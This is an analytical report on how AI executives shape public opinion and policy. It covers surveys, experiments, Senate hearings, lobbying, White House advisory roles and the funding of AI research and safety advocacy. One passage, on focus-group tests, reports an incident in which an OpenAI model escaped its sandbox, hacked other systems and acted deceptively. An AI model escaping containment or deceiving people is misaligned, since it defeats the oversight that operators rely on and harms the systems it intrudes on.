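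Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested arguments much closer to those of the AI elite. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictional politician who said AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to promote them. Others read a statement that said the technologies would destroy jobs and make work worse, and promised to protect workers. A third statement combined the two views.

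Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the mixed one by 4. About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only around 3% did when the researchers gave them a link. The optimistic and mixed statements made people slightly less willing to sign.

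Some critics of hype argue that words such as "think" and "decide" make software sound like a person and so inflate what the public expects of it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans several pages about AI to read and questioned them before and after. Some passages described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the matching passages referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on losing control of AI, replacing workers or whether AI was good for society. A separate group of 97 people read published articles about catastrophic risks, and their views changed substantially. A speaker's claims about AI seem to matter more than the metaphors, at least over a single sitting.

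Many people evidently get their opinions on AI policy from what others tell them, so it matters whom they hear from. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to get their tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Working for the algorithm affected people's job satisfaction and performance, but weeks later it had not changed their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education. Reading expert commentary did change those views, and the change was still there days later. Sceptics who read about AI's accuracy and consistency became more favourable, and people who read about racial bias became less so.

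Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed an experiment within a representative American survey. They randomly varied the content and source of news messages about racial bias in automated decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of language models. According to a Columbia Data Science Institute profile of Raviv, she has learned from this and other studies that information from trusted, nonpartisan sources can shift people's views significantly, while first-hand experience of AI has limited effect on their views about policy. The profile does not separate the effect of the source from that of the information. Its finding about trusted sources is also a poor guide to the influence of executives, whom most of the public does not trust.

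The nearest thing to a test with executives is a set of focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In two rounds, in late July and in August 2026, conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial up or down to show their reactions as they listened. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

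In the second round, Engagious presented participants with an incident instead of the three executives. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real to them.

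The test cannot establish that events persuade people and executives do not. Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds. For example, it dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. It was also looking for the most effective case for safety rules, and it gives no figures for the size of the effect.

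Engagious also tested an optimistic script. Participants doubted its claims about health, longevity, food and the economy, and they did not accept that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, a promise much like Andreessen's. The script came from people who wanted to defeat it, and an optimist might have written a better one. Still, both kinds of claim executives typically make did poorly with at least part of the audience.

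Campaigners have also tested which dangers get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tried messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers want stricter rules on AI, so they had a reason to look for messages that work, but not to find that the safety movement's best-known message was its weakest. People can also be concerned about a danger without being mobilised by it, and the paper cites polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

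In June 2026 Verasight (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about a proposal for transferring stock in AI companies. When the question tied the proposal to Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, 48% of Republicans still supported it. Sanders is a politician with no AI company, but the result suggests that people can still support an idea they like when it comes from a political opponent.

### What the public wants

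Polls on AI regulation usually ask people whether they favour it, and most say yes. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked people to choose between kinds of regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, about 2,000 in each country. They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which each person compares two imaginary proposals and picks the better one. Each proposal puts either safety or innovation first, leaves the rules to either governments or technology companies, and applies either nationally or internationally. A computer combines these features at random, so the researchers can calculate how much each one changes a proposal's chance of being chosen.

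If people did not care about a feature, proposals with it would win half of the time. Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, a gap of 12 points. The preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. People in every country favoured safety over innovation, though in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Americans preferred rules made by governments to rules made by companies, and had no clear preference between national and international rules. Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting companies regulate themselves.

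Respondents gave up nothing by choosing safety, which is hard to reject in the abstract. They might choose differently if they learned that a safety rule would delay a medical treatment or raise the price of a service they use. A large minority also chose innovation, despite the 12-point gap. But even the less popular options scored above the middle of the rating scale, so opposition to all regulation was uncommon.

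Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. The privileged group cared less about putting safety before innovation but was more supportive of government authority over companies. These are professionals in general rather than the AI elite, but lawmakers and journalists mostly meet people like them. Across the whole sample, trust in technology companies did not predict support for regulation, while seeing AI as a high risk did. Improving an executive's public image would therefore not necessarily reduce public support for regulation.

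An American poll from September 2026, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, gives a similar picture. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. About half thought promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, which is Trump's reason for not slowing down. Leaders of some leading AI companies had called for a slowdown by then, which put them closer to the public than to the president on that point.

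Voters also seem to prefer compulsory rules to promises. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that they favoured required over voluntary review of the most capable models before release by nearly three to one. The least popular idea in the survey was preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. AIPI is an advocacy group that chose its own questions, and it examined how far wording affected the answers, so the exact ratio is less reliable than the direction of the preference.

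*Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey of November 2026 had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interest, a smaller share than for any other group in the survey. Young adults are harsher. In August, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine executives to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Alex Karp of the data company Palantir did worst, with 81% not trusting him, followed by Zuckerberg at 71%, Musk at 70% and Altman at 69%. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35% trusted him. About three in four did not trust Amodei, according to *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026).

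Some of this distrust probably has little to do with the individuals. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,000 adults that April, 50% were not familiar with Amodei and only 13% viewed him unfavourably. Young people may know him better than older people do, but many who said they did not trust him may have been reacting to his job. Altman is better known. In Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), 31% were not familiar with him, 28% viewed him unfavourably and 18% viewed him favourably.

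AI companies' reputations can differ by political party. Axios (2026) reported on an annual ranking of the reputations of 100 well-known brands, in which Anthropic came 15th. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. A new administration took office in between, and several AI companies grew close to it. Americans may be judging AI companies partly by their political ties.

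### Whether the AI elite has changed minds

Executives who promise abundance have not won the public over. In 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and by 2026 more than half said so, according to The News International. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it was getting worse. Opinion might have worsened faster without the promises, but the experiment by Battiston and colleagues suggests that they have a small effect. In it, an optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention by 2.6 points.

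The warnings are harder to assess, because the public worries about many of the things that executives warn of. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) set bleak statements by Altman and Karp beside an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and argued that such talk helps companies raise money but frightens consumers. The statements and the poll result may be connected, but the comparison does not show that they are. People also worry about data centres, harm to children and the loss of privacy, and they don't need executives to make them aware of these problems.

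The timing suggests that executives' warnings had a modest effect at most. In late 2024, 66% of people in Battiston and colleagues' sample who had read no statement already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Amodei gave his interview about white-collar work the following May. In March 2026, after months of headlines about it, 7 in 10 Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would cut jobs. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so opinion could have shifted by several points without the comparison showing it, but a large shift is unlikely. Earlier forecasts by executives and decades of films and news stories about robots may have contributed to the pessimism of 2024.

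The extinction statement of May 2023 had no visible lasting effect on the public either. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people had ever searched the internet for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when stories appeared about a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, with the sharpest change among young adults. If the 2023 warnings had driven opinion, attitudes should have worsened soon afterwards.

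Some executives and the public agree on policy, but this does not show that either persuaded the other. In the first round of Engagious' tests, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported government testing of their models. The companies may have adopted a popular position, or both groups may have found it sensible.

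An unpopular AI elite can still get its way, because very few Americans name technology as the country's main problem. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, insiders and institutions mostly decide it. If so, executives benefit more from public inattention than from changing people's minds about AI. Public attention could grow, since 74% of voters in the AIPI survey expected AI to become a more important political issue.

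None of these studies shows how an executive's name changes a claim's effect on readers. Researchers could test this with one sentence, such as Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. One group would read it with his name attached, and a second would also read that his company sells AI. A third would see it attributed to a labour economist, and a fourth to unnamed "experts", as in Hawley's announcement. A fifth would read nothing. The researchers would then ask everyone what they expected to happen to jobs and which policies they supported, and ask again a few weeks later.

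Comparing the first two groups would show whether people discount a claim when they learn about a conflict of interest. Comparing the first and fourth would show whether removing the name made the warning more convincing, as it might when many people distrust the speaker. A second set of groups could read a promise instead of a warning, to test whether audiences trust executives more when they admit bad news.

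The experiment would have to be large, because differences between messengers are likely to be small. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two groups at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The results of Brodeur and colleagues on regulation imply that σ is about 47 on their 200-point scale. Detecting a difference of 5 points would therefore take 16 × 2,209 / 25, or about 1,400 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had. Five groups would need 7,000 people, about half as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

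Even then, the volunteers would have read the claim once, while a newspaper reader may see it dozens of times. Hou and colleagues warn that small effects could build up with repetition. To measure any such buildup, researchers could survey the same people regularly, record which podcasts and news outlets they follow, and compare the answers of people who heard a widely reported warning with those of people who missed it.

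## Whom lawmakers hear from

Executives who fail to persuade the public can still speak to lawmakers directly. They can testify at hearings, comment on proposed rules, meet officials privately, sit on advisory councils or take government jobs. Hearings produce full transcripts, but private meetings usually leave no record, so the best evidence is about the more public routes, which may not be the most important.

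### Six Senate hearings on AI

In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI, covering possible rules, the effect on journalism, election deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) and the views of industry insiders. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the 15 hours of testimony for ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared. She argues that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and that senators adopted its outlook.

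Leach's own list of witnesses supports a weaker claim. She writes at one point that industry representatives were ten of sixteen participants, or 63%, but her appendix lists 21 people. Eight of them, or 38%, were serving executives of technology firms, including Altman, Amodei and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Leach also classes two professors, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as partly industry, which probably explains her ten. But Marcus is one of the industry's best-known critics and Bengio warns of catastrophe, so neither represented it in the ordinary sense. Three more witnesses had worked with Google or OpenAI and testified as former insiders.

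Leach finds three stories about AI that recur across the hearings, one of which is that it will bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses", such as curing cancer and helping to stop climate change, without that caveat. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, more cautiously said that drug companies "could" use AI to find new treatments. The largest promise came from Stuart Russell, a professor who campaigns for AI safety, who valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more if anyone succeeds in building it.

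Lawmakers also hear that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Altman said his company could release its systems gradually or build a very powerful one in secret and release it all at once. He did not mention the option of not building the technology. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the witnesses that day, Bengio and Russell, had signed a public letter asking for one.

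The third story presents AI as a contest between nations. Rijul Gupta, who runs the start-up DeepMedia, warned against copying China's state-driven rules and contrasted them with Europe's emphasis on rights and America's on markets. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons wanted to promote AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy, in contrast to the values he said China was building into its systems.

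The order of events weakens Leach's account of who influenced whom. Senator Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third, and Senator Coons raised China at the first, before Gupta did at the fifth. The senators can't have taken these ideas from those witnesses, though they may have heard them earlier from other executives. Leach also doesn't count how often senators kept a witness's caveats, and every senator she quotes is a Democrat. Her best example is Blumenthal's remark about cancer, because it came after Altman's and left out what Altman had admitted.

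Senators who believed that AI was inevitable seem to have ruled out a pause for that reason, but they still wanted regulation. At the first hearing, Altman himself proposed that the government license the most powerful models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework that included licensing.

Leach reports a more consistent pattern in an earlier debate, over privacy. The legal scholar Ari Waldman examined more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings on the subject held between 2015 and 2020, and found that executives always described privacy as a matter of users' choice and control. That definition favours companies because they can meet it by offering settings and consent forms while collecting as much data as before.

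### How the AI hearings compare with others

An industry share of 38% is hard to interpret without knowing who normally testifies. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You compiled a record of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and classified nearly all of them by affiliation. The table sorts Leach's 21 witnesses in roughly the same way.

| Affiliation | All hearings, 1960–2018 | Six AI hearings, 2023–24 |
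|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 17% | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Universities and think tanks | 8% | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Federal agencies | 25% | None |
| State and local government | 11% | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Others | 39% | 2 of 21 (10%) |

The 11 business witnesses include three from the news and broadcasting industries, who came to complain about AI companies. Business had about three times its usual share of witnesses, but researchers had about four times theirs, so the hearings did not favour companies over academics. Federal officials, who would have known most about enforcing a new law, were missing.

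Twenty-one witnesses are too few for exact comparisons, and the usual mix varies with the committee and the purpose of the hearing. Officials dominate hearings on defence and veterans, while business is more prominent in those on banking and energy. Ban and colleagues found that House committees invite more companies and researchers when they are exploring a subject, as they mostly were in the AI hearings, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups when they are considering a specific bill. They also invite more federal officials at the exploratory stage, which makes the absence of any from the AI hearings more surprising.

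Who testifies affects what lawmakers learn. Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in House testimony and found that federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of them, while ordinary citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap was small, about 32 words in testimony of average length, and a witness can use analytical words to make a false claim.

### Written comments and private meetings

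Federal agencies make detailed rules under the laws that Congress passes, and they usually have to publish a proposal and consider public comments. Critics worry that companies win at this stage by overwhelming regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 substantial comments that ten agencies had received on AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand.

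Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the view that comments alone let the industry control what regulators know. But counting citations can miss industry influence, because a professor's comment may cite research that a company paid for or produced, and a company can supply its own figures without citing anything.

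The study's researchers collected 13,698 public comments and set aside 10,452, mostly because they were under two pages long. Individuals wrote 8,327 of those, about three in five of all the comments collected. Short personal comments may have little effect, since former environmental regulators told other researchers that they valued data and technical recommendations. Even long comments often change nothing. In Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

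Outsiders learn about private contact with lawmakers mostly by asking the people involved. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None of the interviewees worked for developers of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

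| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that rules would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for research or supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing little about how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | Treating people who build AI as the only real experts |
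| Influence on the media | 7 | Shaping coverage that officials then read |

Interviewees named donations and gifts as important in four interviews, but named information overload, the tactic that Tran and colleagues tested, in only one. These counts show what informed people believed at the time, not how much each channel changed policy.

Interviewees said that politicians feel they have to meet lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub, and that some want to be seen near "the cool tech CEO". The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, which outsiders can seldom check.

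People also move between government and industry and take their contacts with them. Cédric O, a former French official with a reputation as a critic of technology companies, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted it. In Washington, a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two people at the first of Schumer's private forums on AI. That alone does not prove that the hire gained Microsoft access, because the company was also OpenAI's largest backer and an obvious guest.

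Senator Chuck Schumer held the first AI Insight Forum on 13 September 2023, separately from the public hearings. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang attended, along with union leaders, civil-rights campaigners and researchers. Senators could hear rival executives and their critics in one room. Because the session was closed to the public, voters could not find out which claims anyone had challenged.

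Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed the popular theory that big firms want strict rules to keep rivals out. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They identify 249 instances of the mechanisms of capture, which are not necessarily instances of harm, and call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

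### Advisory councils and government posts

Some members of the AI elite have advised the government in official roles. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it until it closed in 2021. Other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as academics and former officials. In March 2020 the commission recommended that the government pay for computing infrastructure for AI researchers as a way of "democratizing" access. Meredith Whittaker, whom Leach quotes, objected to that word. Leach argues that the money would serve the industry's interest in spreading very large models. Universities, which could not afford the computing power, had also asked for such help, so the proposal could have benefited both them and the industry.

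The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House, now has an even larger share of executives. Trump named its first 13 members on 25 March 2026. They include Andreessen, Zuckerberg, Huang, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of the software company Oracle. Catz had also sat on Schmidt's commission. The only university scientist is the physicist John Martinis. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists and only two were chief executives (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). Companies used to send their heads of research, who are closer to the technical work. The White House said it would add more members, up to a limit of 24, so the balance could still change.

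Several of the council's executives studied engineering or computer science, and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, has a doctorate in electrical engineering. The problem is that at least eight of the 13 members lead, own or invest in large companies that profit from AI. Their agreement on a policy would be weak evidence for it, for the reason Goldman gives about people who share an interest.

David Sacks chairs the council jointly with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Trump had chosen Sacks in December 2024 to oversee AI and cryptocurrency policy, and Nover's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* described him as a close friend of Musk. Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days' work, but he kept the post for more than a year by spreading the days out. Reuters reported his departure on 26 March 2026, the day after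 Trump announced the council. Sacks said his new role would let him advise on a broader range of technology.

The ethics waivers that let Sacks and his firm keep their technology investments covered a job he has since left, but he has kept his influence. Two months after leaving, he called Trump about the order on testing AI models. In July the Revolving Door Project was still accusing him of steering AI policy to benefit the industry. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him a top Trump adviser on AI and reported his view that fears about the technology were "becoming a panic".

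Musk held the same kind of temporary post from January to May 2025, when he ran the Department of Government Efficiency, a project to cut federal spending and staff. The White House said he would excuse himself if a conflict of interest arose, which left much of the judgement to him. He did not always get his way, since the administration backed the OpenAI data-centre plan that he attacked.

Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump about the testing order in May 2026, when none of them held a full-time government job. Ethics rules apply to government posts, so they do little to limit this kind of influence. That September, Trump said he would appoint a new AI czar, an official who coordinates AI policy. In *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, Gold (2026) called this an attempt to counter the industry's bad publicity and doubted that it would work.

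### What gets lawmakers' attention

Access matters more if lawmakers respond to what they hear. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested this with a field experiment on American state legislators. In late 2021, working with a nonpartisan AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices, nearly all of them, and randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the message. Some versions told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error. Others gave expert information with fact sheets, and the control versions only described the think tank. Half of the emails stressed economic and international competition, and half stressed social and ethical effects.

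The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links or signed up for or attended an online seminar. Engagement was 28% higher than in the control group for expert information and 34% higher for stories. These are relative increases, so if 10% of the control offices had responded, the other rates would be 12.8% and 13.4%. The two results were too close to show that stories work better than expert information. Ethical and economic versions did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held in both parties. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

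Engagement does not show how a legislator will vote. A click may come from a junior staffer, and a legislator can attend a seminar and then vote with the party. Every email came from a think tank, so the experiment cannot show whether an executive's name would have drawn more clicks. It also took place before ChatGPT brought legislators more emails about AI. Still, it gives a reason to take founders' stories seriously, since a vivid story about AI held legislative offices' attention at least as well as a fact sheet.

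Other experiments have looked at positions as well as clicks. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) gave local and state policymakers expert findings on disputed policies and found that they moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. In the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes preparing briefings on 16 real bills and giving about 75 members of a southern state's legislature four each, chosen at random, to see how the information changed their positions. The think tank presents his work as grounds for optimism about lawmakers. That optimism is justified if the briefer is honest, but a lobbyist can benefit from the same openness to information.

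Public attention to AI may also lead members of Congress to discuss it more. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million Twitter posts that used the hashtag #AI with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. In weeks when public posting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 22% more than their average of 6.7 messages. The effect of congressional posts on public posting was only about 2%. Public posts about innovation and the economy predicted about 20% more such posts from Congress. The figure was 13% for posts about ethics, which could have been chance, and close to zero for posts about international competition.

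The results do not establish that Congress ignores the public's ethical concerns. Given the margins of error implied by Schiff's published figures, the estimates range from about 4% to 36% for innovation and −5% to 31% for ethics. These ranges largely overlap, so the data cannot show that one kind of concern has more influence than the other. People who used #AI in their posts also differed from the general public, and many probably worked in technology. Schiff warns that the results do not prove cause, because the same event could have prompted both groups to post.

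The study shows more clearly that Congress's interest in ethics came from outside Twitter. Almost none of its members' posts on AI used ethical terms at the start of 2017, but about half did by the end of 2019, while the share of the public's posts that did rose only from about 5% to 8%. Schiff's data include the New York Times but no companies or campaign groups, so they can't show who changed the conversation.

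### What officials know without the industry

Industry influence comes partly from officials' uncertainty. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed. Most did not expect to make such decisions in the next few years. Members of Congress have more staff and may feel better informed, but they must settle harder questions.

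Although the officials felt uninformed, their support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who thought AI's overall effect by 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT's release between the surveys may explain these changes, though Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences. Most of the officials had not adopted the case against regulation that investors such as Andreessen were making.

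Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because regulators have little view into advanced systems and companies can give them expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for people with knowledge, but that the dominant technology companies that supply it "are not disinterested".

In April 2026, a House subcommittee invited AI executives and academics to a discussion. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), several members were alarmed by Mythos. They knew about its abilities because Anthropic had announced them. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Eric Burlison, another Republican, praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Spencer Overton,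 a law professor, reminded the members that voters looked to them, not to companies, for protection.

Technical help can also narrow a debate. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have the most data, much as the military does when somebody questions a strategy. Politicians who accept those terms may discuss how to test a model but never who should bear the risk. Adding technical staff to congressional offices helps with technical questions like these, but the staffer thought it also made the strictest forms of regulation less likely. That may be because experts see flaws in strict rules, or because industry funds some of their posts.

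Congress created its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 to study new technologies. A new Republican majority in the House closed the office in 1995 as part of a plan to shrink the government. Ban and colleagues used the closure as a natural experiment, comparing the two House committees that had relied on the office most (energy and commerce, and science) with committees that had barely used it.

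After the office closed, the share of the two committees' witnesses who came from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24% relative to the other committees, from an average of 7.3% before. Ban and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of the office's staff, who had helped committees find the right scientists and judge between rival experts. The comparison rests on only two committees, and Congress cut committee staff at the same time. But if the explanation is right, a legislature needs some experts of its own to make good use of outside experts.

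## Who pays for AI research and policy advice

Committees without their own experts rely on experts from universities, think tanks and testing organisations. Companies and wealthy donors pay for much of these experts' work. House rules require witnesses to disclose money from the federal government and foreign governments, but not grants from companies or foundations, so a lawmaker may hear a professor testify without learning who paid for the research.

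### Research that companies can afford

Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, according to *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. About 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Cost explains much of the change. The average industry model in 2021 was 29 times as large as the average academic one, and few universities could afford the computing power to catch up. Stanford's AI Index later put industry's share of notable new models at nearly 90% for 2024, though universities still produced more of the most cited papers.

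These figures support Oxford Political Review's point that universities' need for computing power lets companies steer research, though they don't show that company research is unreliable. A professor who wants to examine how a leading model works inside also usually needs the company's permission. AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that opposes the concentration of power in technology companies, argues that the field's preference for ever bigger models suits the firms that own the computers. That is hard to test because bigger models also worked better, which would have attracted researchers regardless of who funded them.

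### Company money in universities and think tanks

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla argue that technology companies use research grants much as cigarette makers once did. They argue that grants help a company look socially responsible, influence what universities do, steer scientists' choice of questions and find academics whose views it can use. More than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies.

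The tobacco comparison is too strong in one respect. Cigarette companies knew that smoking killed people and paid for research to cast doubt on the link. Nobody has shown that AI companies have done this, and several publicise the dangers of their own products. Industry grants are also common in engineering and chemistry, and a professor who held a Google scholarship as a student may feel no debt to Google.

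Abdalla and Abdalla give stronger evidence that companies could influence academics than that they did. The cancer-drug study that Goldman cites went further by comparing the conclusions of company-funded research with those of other research. An equivalent study of AI would check whether company-funded papers on one subject, such as job losses, reach milder conclusions than other papers.

The best-known case of apparent pressure on a think tank predates ChatGPT. New America, in Washington, had received more than $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation since 1999. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who led its work on monopolies, published a statement praising the European Union for fining Google €2.4 billion. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, then told him that his team had to leave. The New York Times reported that August that she said he had been a bad colleague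 and that Google's money had nothing to do with it. The timing supports Lynn's view that the money mattered, but Slaughter's account could still be true. Outsiders heard about the dispute only because somebody had to leave, so they would have no such dispute to hear about at a think tank that never hired its donors' critics.

Companies have also paid for staff in Congress. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting an American Association for the Advancement of Science program that had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices.

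### Sacks's charge against the donors

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that Americans distrust AI because of a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The donors he had in mind belong to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some of its members prioritise preventing catastrophes, including any that AI might cause. Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of the critics who call fear of AI a technopanic. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a halt to advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a few people, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam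 Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud.

Sacks has a conflict of interest, because his firm invests in AI companies, but his figure was reasonable. Most of the money has come through Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up to give away their fortune. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving that same month, and by then had spent more than $580 million on AI safety, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and training people for the field. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

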